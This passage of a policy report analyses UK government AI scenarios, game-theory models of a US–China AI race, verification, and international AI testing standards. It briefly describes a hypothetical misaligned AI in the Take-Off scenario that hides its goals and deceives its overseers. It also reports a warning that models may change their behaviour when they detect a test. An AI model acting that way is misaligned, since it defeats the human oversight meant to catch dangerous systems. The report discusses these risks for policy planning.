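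| Capability rises | Cooperation falls, though it may rise | Powerful systems drive an arms race, but could also alarm states into cooperating |
| Capability rises | Security falls | Safety measures tend to lag behind new abilities |

This table shows two opposite feedback loops. Take-Off follows a vicious one, in which better AI intensifies the race, the race weakens security, and governments trust each other less and race harder. Augmented Growth follows a corrective one, in which security failures frighten governments into cooperating, and cooperation improves security.

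The correction fails in Take-Off partly because governments can only react to harm they notice, and the misaligned system makes its incidents look isolated and its repairs look successful. But visible harm isn't always enough. Open Frontier has rogue systems and serious cyberattacks in plain view, and its governments still don't cooperate much. The same doubt arose over the treaty in BCG's AI Abundance scenario, which also depends on a disaster to bring states together.

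The office's account of how cooperation relates to capability pairs low cooperation with high capability, on the grounds that powerful systems contribute to an arms race. It omits a link that matters in Open Frontier, where conflict between states interrupts the supply of chips and so slows AI down. Both effects seem plausible, because rivalry gives states a reason to spend more on AI and also to cut off each other's supplies. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the chip factories keep running.

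The 2023 edition already included most of these links. The experts consulted by the Government Office for Science thought that low cooperation fit best with high capability and less safe systems, and high cooperation with safer systems, wider use and tightly controlled access. They observed that cooperation and safety both seemed fairly low at the time, and judged it plausible that the two were related.

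### Why security and cooperation rise together

Across the five scenarios of 2026, the scores for security and cooperation have a correlation of about 0.69. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship, from −1 (exactly, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly, with both rising together).

The calculation starts with the average of each column, which is 3.2 for security and 2.4 for cooperation. It then multiplies each scenario's distance from one average by its distance from the other.

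| Scenario | Security minus 3.2 | Cooperation minus 2.4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Open Frontier | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.48 |
| Augmented Growth | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.68 |
| Transformation Economy | 0.8 | −1.4 | −1.12 |
| Take-Off | −2.2 | −1.4 | 3.08 |

The products add up to 7.6. The squares of the security distances add up to 10.8 and those of the cooperation distances to 11.2. The correlation is 7.6 ÷ √(10.8 × 11.2), or about 0.69. If Augmented Growth's cooperation were 4, as in the chart description, the correlation would be about 0.68.

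The office chose these five hypothetical worlds and their scores after deciding that cooperation and security support each other. The correlation reflects that assumption, so it isn't evidence that cooperation makes AI safer.

In the 2023 scores, the correlation between safety and cooperation is only about 0.22. Cooperation correlates negatively with capability, at about −0.79, but this weakens to −0.29 in 2026. The world can't have changed that much in three years, and the experts' basic view of the links hardly changed. The correlations changed because the office picked different scenarios. Adding a sixth, in which states cooperate fully (5) but still lose control of their AI (security 1), would lower the correlation of 0.69 to about 0.18.

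The number still matters to anyone who uses the set, because it shows how far these two axes are from the independence that the office recommends. If a policy works in Augmented Growth but fails in Take-Off, its designers can't tell whether it needed cooperation, secure systems or slower progress, because all three differ between the two scenarios.

### The exception and the missing case

Transformation Economy is the exception to the pattern, scoring 4 for security but 1 for cooperation. Across the other four scenarios, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.96. Transformation Economy is also hard to reconcile with the office's statement that no country can guarantee security unilaterally. In this scenario, technical research makes systems generally behave as their operators intend, and the two leading companies are both American. Serious misuse continues, partly because open-weight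 models still help attackers, but frontier systems are mostly safe.

Transformation Economy and Augmented Growth both have a capability score of 3, and the office describes their technology in almost the same words. Cooperation falls from 5 in one to 1 in the other, but security falls only from 5 to 4. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that cooperation adds very little safety at this level of technology. The scenarios also differ in other ways, especially in how many companies are at the frontier, and cooperation has an odd meaning in Transformation Economy. Even so, the small gap in security is surprising if one takes the causal links seriously.

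None of the five scenarios combines an AI take-off with international cooperation. Capability reaches 5, the highest level, in only one scenario, and cooperation there is 1. This fits the office's expectation that powerful AI will drive an arms race, but the office also says that powerful AI could mobilise cooperation.

Such a scenario would show, as Take-Off can't, whether cooperation between states would make a system with hidden goals less dangerous. The hidden goals in Take-Off arise by accident in training, and states that cooperate could make the same mistake. But cooperation would remove the pressure to ignore warnings. Operators who didn't fear a rival could keep a suspicious system away from critical infrastructure while they investigated it, though this might not be enough if the system hid its intentions well. Without such a scenario, a planner may conclude that superhuman AI always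 comes with an arms race, which is a contested assumption of the set.

When the office revised the set, it removed another combination of scores. The 2023 scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 5 for capability, 4 for safety and 2 for cooperation. Planners could use it to consider what happens if very powerful AI seems to be under control while states fail to agree on how to govern it. The office folded this scenario into Take-Off and cut its safety score to 1.

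### Putting the scenarios to work

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. The first is backcasting, in which a team picks a future it wants and works backwards to the present. Suppose ministers want to fix the main weakness of Augmented Growth by having a reliable way, by 2030, to confirm that states follow the safety standards. They might need a trial among a few allies in 2029, an agreement in 2028 on what inspectors may see, and research on inspection tools in 2027. The team then separates the steps Britain controls from those it can only influence. Britain can pay for the research, but the later steps depend on other governments, as is typical of plans that rely on cooperation.

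Stress testing runs in the other direction, from a policy to the scenarios. In the 2023 edition the office provided a grid with four sets of questions to ask about each future:

- What would make the policy easier or harder to deliver?
- Would it count as a success in 2030, and why?
- Who would benefit and who would suffer?
- What should the government start, stop or change now?

Suppose the UK faces a choice like the middle-power ministry's earlier one, and decides to accept its allies' safety tests for AI used in hospitals and run none of its own. In Augmented Growth, this is easy because shared standards mean that a test in one allied country is worth much the same in another. Hospitals get new tools sooner and the government saves money, so the policy would probably count as a success. Patients would be at risk if a supplier came from a country that only pretended to comply with the standards.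 A small British team that spot-checks imported systems would reduce that risk.

In Transformation Economy, the AI is mostly safe, but the policy still has problems because two American companies supply nearly everything and Britain has little power to demand their test results. Britain might also lose access if relations with Washington soured, and hospitals would lose tools they had come to rely on. To prepare for this scenario, the government could write a right to see test results into its contracts now, while more suppliers are competing, and keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute. Such models are about 18 months behind the frontier in this scenario, which may be good enough for a lot of hospital work.

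Both scenarios leave room for relying on allies, but suggest that Britain shouldn't rely on them for everything. In Take-Off, the leading system deceives the people who oversee it, so a British testing team might also miss the danger. Hospitals would need to be able to run without the system.

The third exercise tests plans against shocks, which are events that seem unlikely but would have large effects. The office distinguishes policies that fail unexpectedly, trends that stop unexpectedly, and surprises. In both editions, its example of a surprise is universal support for industry safety standards. The office therefore treats broad global agreement as something planners don't expect but should be ready for. A department could supply the missing scenario by adding this shock to Take-Off, then ask which of its plans would change.

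In 2023 the Government Office for Science included "global dissonance" as a wildcard, its term for a possible but unlikely outcome. In it, states impose export controls, build separate chip supply chains and neglect safety as they race to improve their AI systems. By 2026 much of this had moved into the main scenarios. Governments make growing use of trade controls even in Slow Burn, a fairly calm scenario.

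*UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports that departments can also apply six prompts to each scenario. One prompt is to consider how people in another part of the world would see the scenario and whether they would prefer a different future. This is useful for Augmented Growth, because an official in Beijing might well see safety standards written by the EU and the Five Eyes as rules that rivals had made without China.

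The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used the scenarios, but it describes only one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them to test its plans for the health and care system. It decided that advanced AI was coming in any case, so it assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each one further into the future to put the system under more strain. Then it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and what they would mean for patients and staff.

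The department also redefined the cooperation axis to cover whether the UK builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. That makes sense for a health service, which can do nothing about an arms race but has to choose suppliers. The new axis is closer to the dependence in Transformation Economy than to relations between rival powers. With the two slow-progress scenarios gone, the cooperation scores are 5, 1 and 1, with none in the middle of the scale. The case study describes how the department ran the exercise but doesn't name any policy that changed as a result.

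## The US–China race as a game

Powerful AI could start an arms race between states or frighten them into working together, and the Government Office for Science's scenarios allow for both. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show what makes each outcome more likely. In most models of a race between the United States and China, a large prize for finishing first and each side's fear that the other will cheat push the two countries towards nationalism. A shared danger pushes them towards cooperation, but usually only if each can tell what the other is doing.

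### A small example

Suppose each country can either race, which means building AI as fast as possible and neglecting safety, or hold back. The table gives one country's payoffs on an arbitrary scale where higher is better, and the other country faces the same numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives a payoff of 5 instead of 4, and if the rival races, it gives 2 instead of 0. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, though they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't help, because each country gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

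These numbers leave out the danger of the AI itself. Suppose that if either country races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which they each lose 20 points. That lowers each country's expected payoff by 2 points in every outcome except the one where both hold back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | −2 |
| **Race** | 3 | 0 |

A country that expects its rival to hold back should now do the same, since a payoff of 4 is better than 3. But if the rival races, racing is still the better reply, because the risk of disaster exists either way and holding back would also mean losing the race. This kind of game is called a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

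How much trust does it take? Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected payoffs are:

- **Hold back:** 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2
- **Race:** 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Holding back is better when 6p − 2 is greater than 3p, which means p is more than two-thirds. A government that puts p at 60% will race, even though it would prefer that neither country did.

The worse the expected disaster, the less sure a country has to be that its rival will hold back. If the expected loss is c instead of 2, the required probability is 2/(c + 1), which is 40% for a loss of 4 and 20% for a loss of 9. It never reaches zero, so fear of AI alone isn't enough to make a country hold back against a rival that is certain to race. If the loss is 1 or less, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and no amount of trust is enough to make a country hold back.

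### What verification does to the numbers

Verification helps in two ways, the simpler of which is by giving a government evidence about its rival. Suppose inspectors catch a racing rival half the time and never accuse an innocent one. If they find nothing, the government that put the chance of restraint at 60% should raise it to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%. That is above the two-thirds threshold, so a clean report from fairly poor inspectors is enough to change the government's decision.

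Verification also reduces what a country can gain by cheating. If its rival finds out early enough, the rival can start racing too, and both end up with the payoff for a mutual race. If inspectors again catch half of all violations, this time early enough for the other side to respond, racing alone is worth the average of 3 and 0, which is 1.5, and holding back alone is worth the average of −2 and 0, which is −1. The trust a country needs falls from 67% to 29%.

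| Violations caught in time | Trust needed without the disaster cost | Trust needed with the disaster cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | No amount is enough | 67% |
| A quarter | No amount is enough | 46% |
| Half | 67% | 29% |
| Nine in ten | 11% | 5% |

The middle column starts from the original prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors who catch half of all violations turn it into a trust dilemma, with the same two-thirds threshold that the shared danger produced without inspectors. Good inspections can therefore partly replace a shared fear of AI, but only if they catch violations in time. If a head start of a few weeks were decisive, a country would discover the cheating too late to respond, and the top row would apply however good the inspectors were.

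### When the prize outweighs the danger

In 2013, before there was much of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled one in which each team could gain speed by giving up some safety. In their model, disaster can become more likely when the teams know more about each other's capabilities. Inspectors who verify an agreement may therefore do good if they reveal only whether a rival is keeping it, but may do harm if they also reveal how close the rival is to winning.

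Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, object that the older model doesn't account for why countries invest in AI in the first place. Their own model has two countries that each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They assume that:

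- exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI
- the country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B
- the two have equal chances if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning falls to x, which is less than half
- if either accelerates, both pay a cost c for risks such as misuse, loss of control or war.

The outcome depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra prize a country can expect if it accelerates alone, is larger or smaller than the shared cost c. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and the slower country wins a quarter of the time. The extra prize is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 3, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma. Their payoffs also imply that the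 trust a country needs is the extra prize divided by the shared cost, which is again two-thirds when the cost is 3.

The formula suggests that governments could make racing less tempting by credibly promising to share the benefits if they win, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Such promises would narrow the gap between winning and losing. In the example, halving that gap halves the trust required.

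In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Either country can punish cheating by accelerating permanently, but this threat deters cheating only if both expect the game to last. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, they can expect nine years of ordinary returns first, compared with one year if the chance is 50%. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the slower path earns high returns. This suggests that an agreement that depends on future rewards gets harder to keep as AGI comes closer, and that governments that want one should seek it early.

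Abraham and colleagues list many ways their model could differ from reality. The most important seems to be that they treat the two countries as identical. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The payoff example shows why he might be right. If mutual restraint would freeze an American lead, it might be worth only 2.5 to China instead of 4. Racing alone is worth 3, so China would race whatever it expected the Americans to do. Knowing this, the Americans would race too. A threat that made racing worth less to China could change this, as could an offer that made restraint worth more.

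### Sabotage

RAND published a gloomier model in June 2026. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but sabotage is each country's dominant strategy, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

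Repetition therefore does harm in Root's analysis, while in the model by Abraham and colleagues it can help. The likely reason is what happens after a betrayal. Punishment deters a cheat only if the victim is still able to punish, and a country that has just lost to a wonder weapon, or to a first strike, may not be. The two papers also offer governments different choices. Abraham and colleagues let a country control only its own speed, whereas in Root's game it can damage its rival. (Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could itself keep the peace, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose.)

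Root does find that conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation could emerge when he includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to other actors. In both RAND papers, restraint becomes attractive once the shared danger is large enough.

### When the danger grows with the prize

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*, although they start from the assumptions of people who want to race. They suppose that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about surviving.

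On those assumptions, a state would have to avoid three dangers to win. First, a nuclear-armed rival might attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished. The rival would have no reason to attack if it didn't realise what was coming, but then there would be no race. It might also hold back because it hadn't noticed the project, which is unlikely for something so large, or because it believed it could win, in which case the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Second, even if the state avoided a war, it could lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. Third, if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country, which could end democracy there.

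Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, their printed table gives 0 to the racer and 2 to the state that holds back. Restraint would then be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. Their argument makes sense if the racer gets the 2 and the other state gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is greater than one in nine. This is why they think even quite unreliable verification could be enough.

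That threshold depends on illustrative numbers, and a second example in the same paper is much less encouraging. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. That means it needs more than 90% confidence in China's restraint, compared with 11% in the first example. The threshold is higher mostly because the second example counts only the risk of losing control and leaves out war and the loss of democracy. Anyone who finds those two dangers far-fetched should expect restraint to require a lot of trust.

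Abraham and colleagues reach a different result mainly because they treat the prize and the danger as independent. In their model, a more valuable AGI makes countries more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman think that a technology able to defeat every other army would, for that reason, be more likely to provoke an attack and more disastrous to lose control of, so the danger grows with the prize. This seems right for a sudden leap to superintelligence but less convincing for AGI that spreads gradually through the economy, a case they explicitly leave aside in *The Manhattan Trap*.

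A few people doubt that racing is more dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. If so, the shared harm from racing would be small, or there would even be a shared benefit. Abraham and colleagues considered a shared benefit and dismissed it as implausible.

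### The dispute over verification

In all the models, a government should race if it is sure that its rival will, so much of the political argument is about whether the United States could ever know what China is doing. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that China had already refused to slow down, and that AI differs from the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union because nobody could check whether China kept its word. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

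If he is right about verification, his conclusion is reasonable, because a government that can't detect cheating, and thinks it likely, should not rely on a promise for its security. Two law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), take the opposite view in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*. They argue that mutual restraint in frontier development is the rational choice for each state. That can't be true in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so their case needs a large shared danger, good verification, or both. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

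Katzke and Futerman explain why such checks are difficult using research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected country. The problem is worst when a technology is in use everywhere and its civilian and military uses look alike. AI in general fits this description, so they expect general AI arms control to fail. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to check, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a state could keep these separate from its military computers. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add further checks.

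They acknowledge in a footnote that their argument weakens if developers learn to train the most capable systems across many scattered sites, or with far less computing power, because there would then be no giant data centre to watch. A data centre's location also doesn't show who is using it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

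Sacks is therefore right that checking AI is harder than counting missiles, but "can't verify" overstates the difficulty. The payoff example suggests that catching half of all violations early enough would make a large difference. Nobody has yet shown whether inspectors could do that well.

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development on safety grounds. He wrote that the United States should hold China back, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales, but also that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The Chinese foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and the state-run Global Times called his proposals a Cold War playbook.

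The two halves of his plan are hard to combine. A longer American lead would leave more time for safety work, and chip controls might give the US something to trade in negotiations. But to China's government, a US that restricts China's access to chips while asking it to slow down looks much like a rival that is racing. OpenAI, another American developer, similarly defends the American lead while calling for cooperation with China on safety.

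Other supporters of an agreement want something much smaller. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes talks that build a common understanding of the risks without negotiating specific outcomes. It reports that David Meale, formerly the second most senior diplomat at the American embassy in Beijing, called for AI governance to be a defining issue of the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also spoke in September of a growing need for cooperation. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, from the newsletter Sinocism, limits the agenda to dangers that neither country can fully protect itself against alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation and engineered diseases.

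The case for limited agreement mostly avoids Sacks's objection rather than answering it. Verification matters when a country would gain by breaking its word, or fears that its rival will. Neither government gains from an accidental nuclear war or from terrorists with biological weapons, so each has reason to keep promises to prevent them, even without inspectors. But such agreements don't slow the race. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that would slow it, using shared warning signs and enforceable brakes meant to work without trust. Such brakes might reduce the need for trust, but someone would still have to confirm that both countries had applied them.

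### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The talks between Trump and Xi have so far produced limited agreements. The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi then met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, with a fourth meeting due in Miami in mid-December.

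The Washington summit created the dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", but the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither announcement mentions inspections or limits on development. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

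Trump ruled out going further, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that he didn't want to open up American AI to a rival. Xi sounded more cautious, saying that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

These agreements barely change the race's payoffs, but they could affect what each side believes about the other. If an AI system caused a blackout in China, an American official could call to explain that it was an accident before Beijing decided it was an attack. Regular talks also give each government a better idea of how seriously the other takes the risks. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according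 to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

The agreement on military AI that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting sounds broader than the 2024 nuclear statement, but its scope is unclear. In the same interview he applied it to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions", which is much narrower. A foreign inspector would also struggle to tell whether a person or a machine had made a decision inside a command centre. Each government has its own reasons to keep control of its forces, which should help the agreement hold. But if machines that decide faster began to win battles, both governments would be tempted to break it.

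### Does talk of a race cause one?

Verity Harding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both study AI policy, object that describing AI as a race between America and China can be self-fulfilling. The payoff example shows how this could happen. Suppose each government is 70% sure the other will hold back. Both hold back, because 70% is above the threshold. Then politicians and companies spend a year insisting that the other side is racing, and confidence falls to 60%. Both now race, though neither the technology nor either country's interests have changed. Each sees the other racing and concludes that the warnings were correct.

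Something similar may already be happening with access to AI models, with each country taking defensive steps that look hostile to the other. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how American officials began deciding who could use the most advanced American models, partly because they suspected that Chinese groups would use them to attack infrastructure. China moved towards closing its own best models because it had the same fear about the United States. Chinese authorities told users to remove Anthropic's models, and American authorities moved towards blocking Chinese ones.

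The reply is that people talk about a race because the rivalry is real. The United States accuses China of extracting capabilities from American systems, and Bessent says that attackers are using Chinese models in cyberattacks. Washington imposed new chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times). The meeting itself was unusually warm, and that friendlier language should have helped more if hostile language were the main problem.

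The United States and China can be real rivals without racing each other to AGI. The Associated Press describes American companies as pursuing the frontier with enormous computing power, while China tries to get cheaper, open models adopted around the world. Abraham and colleagues also note that China may care more about putting AI to use than about building the most advanced systems first. If they are right, American officials who treat every Chinese success as a step towards AGI are underestimating the chance that China would hold back from pursuing it. China's priorities could change, however, and they might change because China believes that America is racing.

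How much the talk matters depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma without inspectors, they race regardless of what they believe about each other, so the talk makes little difference. In a trust dilemma, the talk can decide the outcome, especially when both governments are close to the threshold. The objection is therefore strongest for those who, like Katzke and Futerman, think restraint is within reach.

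## Shared standards or rival technology blocs

The United States and China plan to discuss how to test advanced AI models before release. Test results will help them only if both sides understand what the results mean, which governments can agree on in advance by writing a safety standard. A complete standard specifies what testers measure, how they measure it, and what result is acceptable. Governments can agree on how to measure danger and still disagree about how much danger to accept. If they agree on neither, they may end up in rival blocs, each with its own tests, chips and models.

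### What a standard fixes

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. If its testers write 200 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, they have chosen to measure what the model knows. Finding out whether a beginner could succeed with the model's help would take a separate study with human volunteers.

They also need a method, because testers often adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance, and its score on the questions they practised with will be too high. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by a network of government institutes that test AI, recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. As a rule of thumb, testers use a handful to try things out, 70–80% to tune their prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score (for example, 4, 146 and 50 out of 200 questions).

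Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this also affects the score. Suppose the model gets 60% of the final questions right when it tries them all, but refuses half of them when its safeguards are on. A laboratory that leaves the safeguards on reports 30%, and one that turns them off reports 60%. Both scores are valid, but the lower one is closer to what an ordinary customer would get, and the higher one to what a thief could get by stealing the model and removing its safeguards. NAAIMES lets testers choose, but asks them to record and justify their choice so that others can see why the scores differ.

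Then someone has to set a limit. If it is 50%, a model that gets 30 of the 50 final questions right seems to fail. But the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With 500 final questions and the same score, the range would narrow to 56–64%. Whoever writes the standard has to decide whether to fail a model that is probably over the limit or only one that is almost certainly over it. NAAIMES's guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so its members share advice on measuring danger but have no common limit.

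### The same test at each pole

At the cooperation pole, Britain runs the virus test and sends Japan the score, the settings and the records. Japan repeats a small part of the test and accepts the rest of the results, though it can still apply a stricter limit to the score. The European Union and the United States already use this arrangement, called mutual recognition, for some telecommunications equipment. The developer goes through one test instead of several, and every partner learns quickly about a dangerous model.

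Even close partners would keep some test material secret. Developers could train their models on leaked questions, and a leaked list of the hardest steps in growing a virus would help people who want to cause harm. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises a Canadian proposal that testers be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons or cyberattacks. Their partners would have to take part of the result on trust.

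At the nationalist end of the axis, each government chooses its own test questions and settings. It may also classify the results, because its army would also be interested in a model that could help a terrorist. A company that sells to both blocs pays for two sets of tests. A ministry in a middle power receives a certificate from each bloc and can't tell which model is safer, or even whether the tests covered the same danger.

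Duplicate tests do have one advantage, because when everyone uses the same test, everyone misses the same things and developers can prepare for it. NAAIMES also warns that models may change their behaviour when they notice signs of a test. A second laboratory with a different setup might catch what the first one missed. But laboratories have to compare results to benefit from this, and they can't if their governments keep the results secret.

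### The institutes' network and the standards bodies

The international network NAAIMES is the closest existing example of the cooperative end of the axis. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. The network ran three joint tests in its first year.

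| Date | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | A pilot to see how international testing could work |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and the UK | AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) also used the language exercise to compare AI graders with human ones. Language matters for a common standard because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili, and an English-only test would miss this.

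The United States helped to lead the pilot, but the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) doesn't list it among the participants in the language exercise. It did not take part in the July test either. But it stayed in the network and hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, where they dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also made it easier for the United States to stay, since the Trump administration opposes global AI regulation but does not object to better measurement.

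The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their *Best Practice*. The method they have agreed on after 20 months covers only the simplest kind of test, the kind a computer can grade, and mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much AI helps people do harm. The members plan to work on agents next.

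That is slow compared with AI progress but fairly quick for international standards, which often take about three years at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's members are national standards organisations, including those of the United States and China, so it is one of the few places where the two countries write AI standards together. Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how they assess its risks. A company can be certified under it without anyone testing whether its model can explain how to grow a virus.

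The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. A company that follows a standard the European Commission has formally adopted for this purpose is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A technical committee's choices can therefore carry nearly the force of law. The institutes' work could gain similar weight, because under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are already expected to show that their tests are valid and that others can reproduce them.

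### American and Chinese offers to other countries

The American AI export programme spreads standards by selling products. Trump issued the executive order behind it to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide" (quoted in CyberScoop). Groups of companies offer a "full stack", from chips and data to models, cybersecurity and applications. Companies had submitted 78 applications to the programme by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

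On 16 November the US Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after Trump's term "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains that American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a menu of the packages. The chosen groups also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

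A country that buys a whole package is likely to rely on the tests its American suppliers have run, and its engineers learn to use American tools. If it later wanted a Chinese model, it would have to check that model against the rest of the package. A government can therefore adopt American standards without signing any agreement about them. But these standards may not cover the worst dangers. The packages have to include cybersecurity to protect an AI system from hackers, which is different from testing whether the system could help someone carry out a hack.

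It isn't clear how much difference the programme will make. Selection brings government support but no contract, and only 19 companies lead the 33 groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government may be approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Buyers also have a reason to hesitate, since in June 2026 they lost access to the most advanced American models for a few weeks.

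China is offering membership of an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at a conference that also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to Fudan University. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, and eight more joined soon afterwards. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), so it is too early to say whether it will write safety tests.

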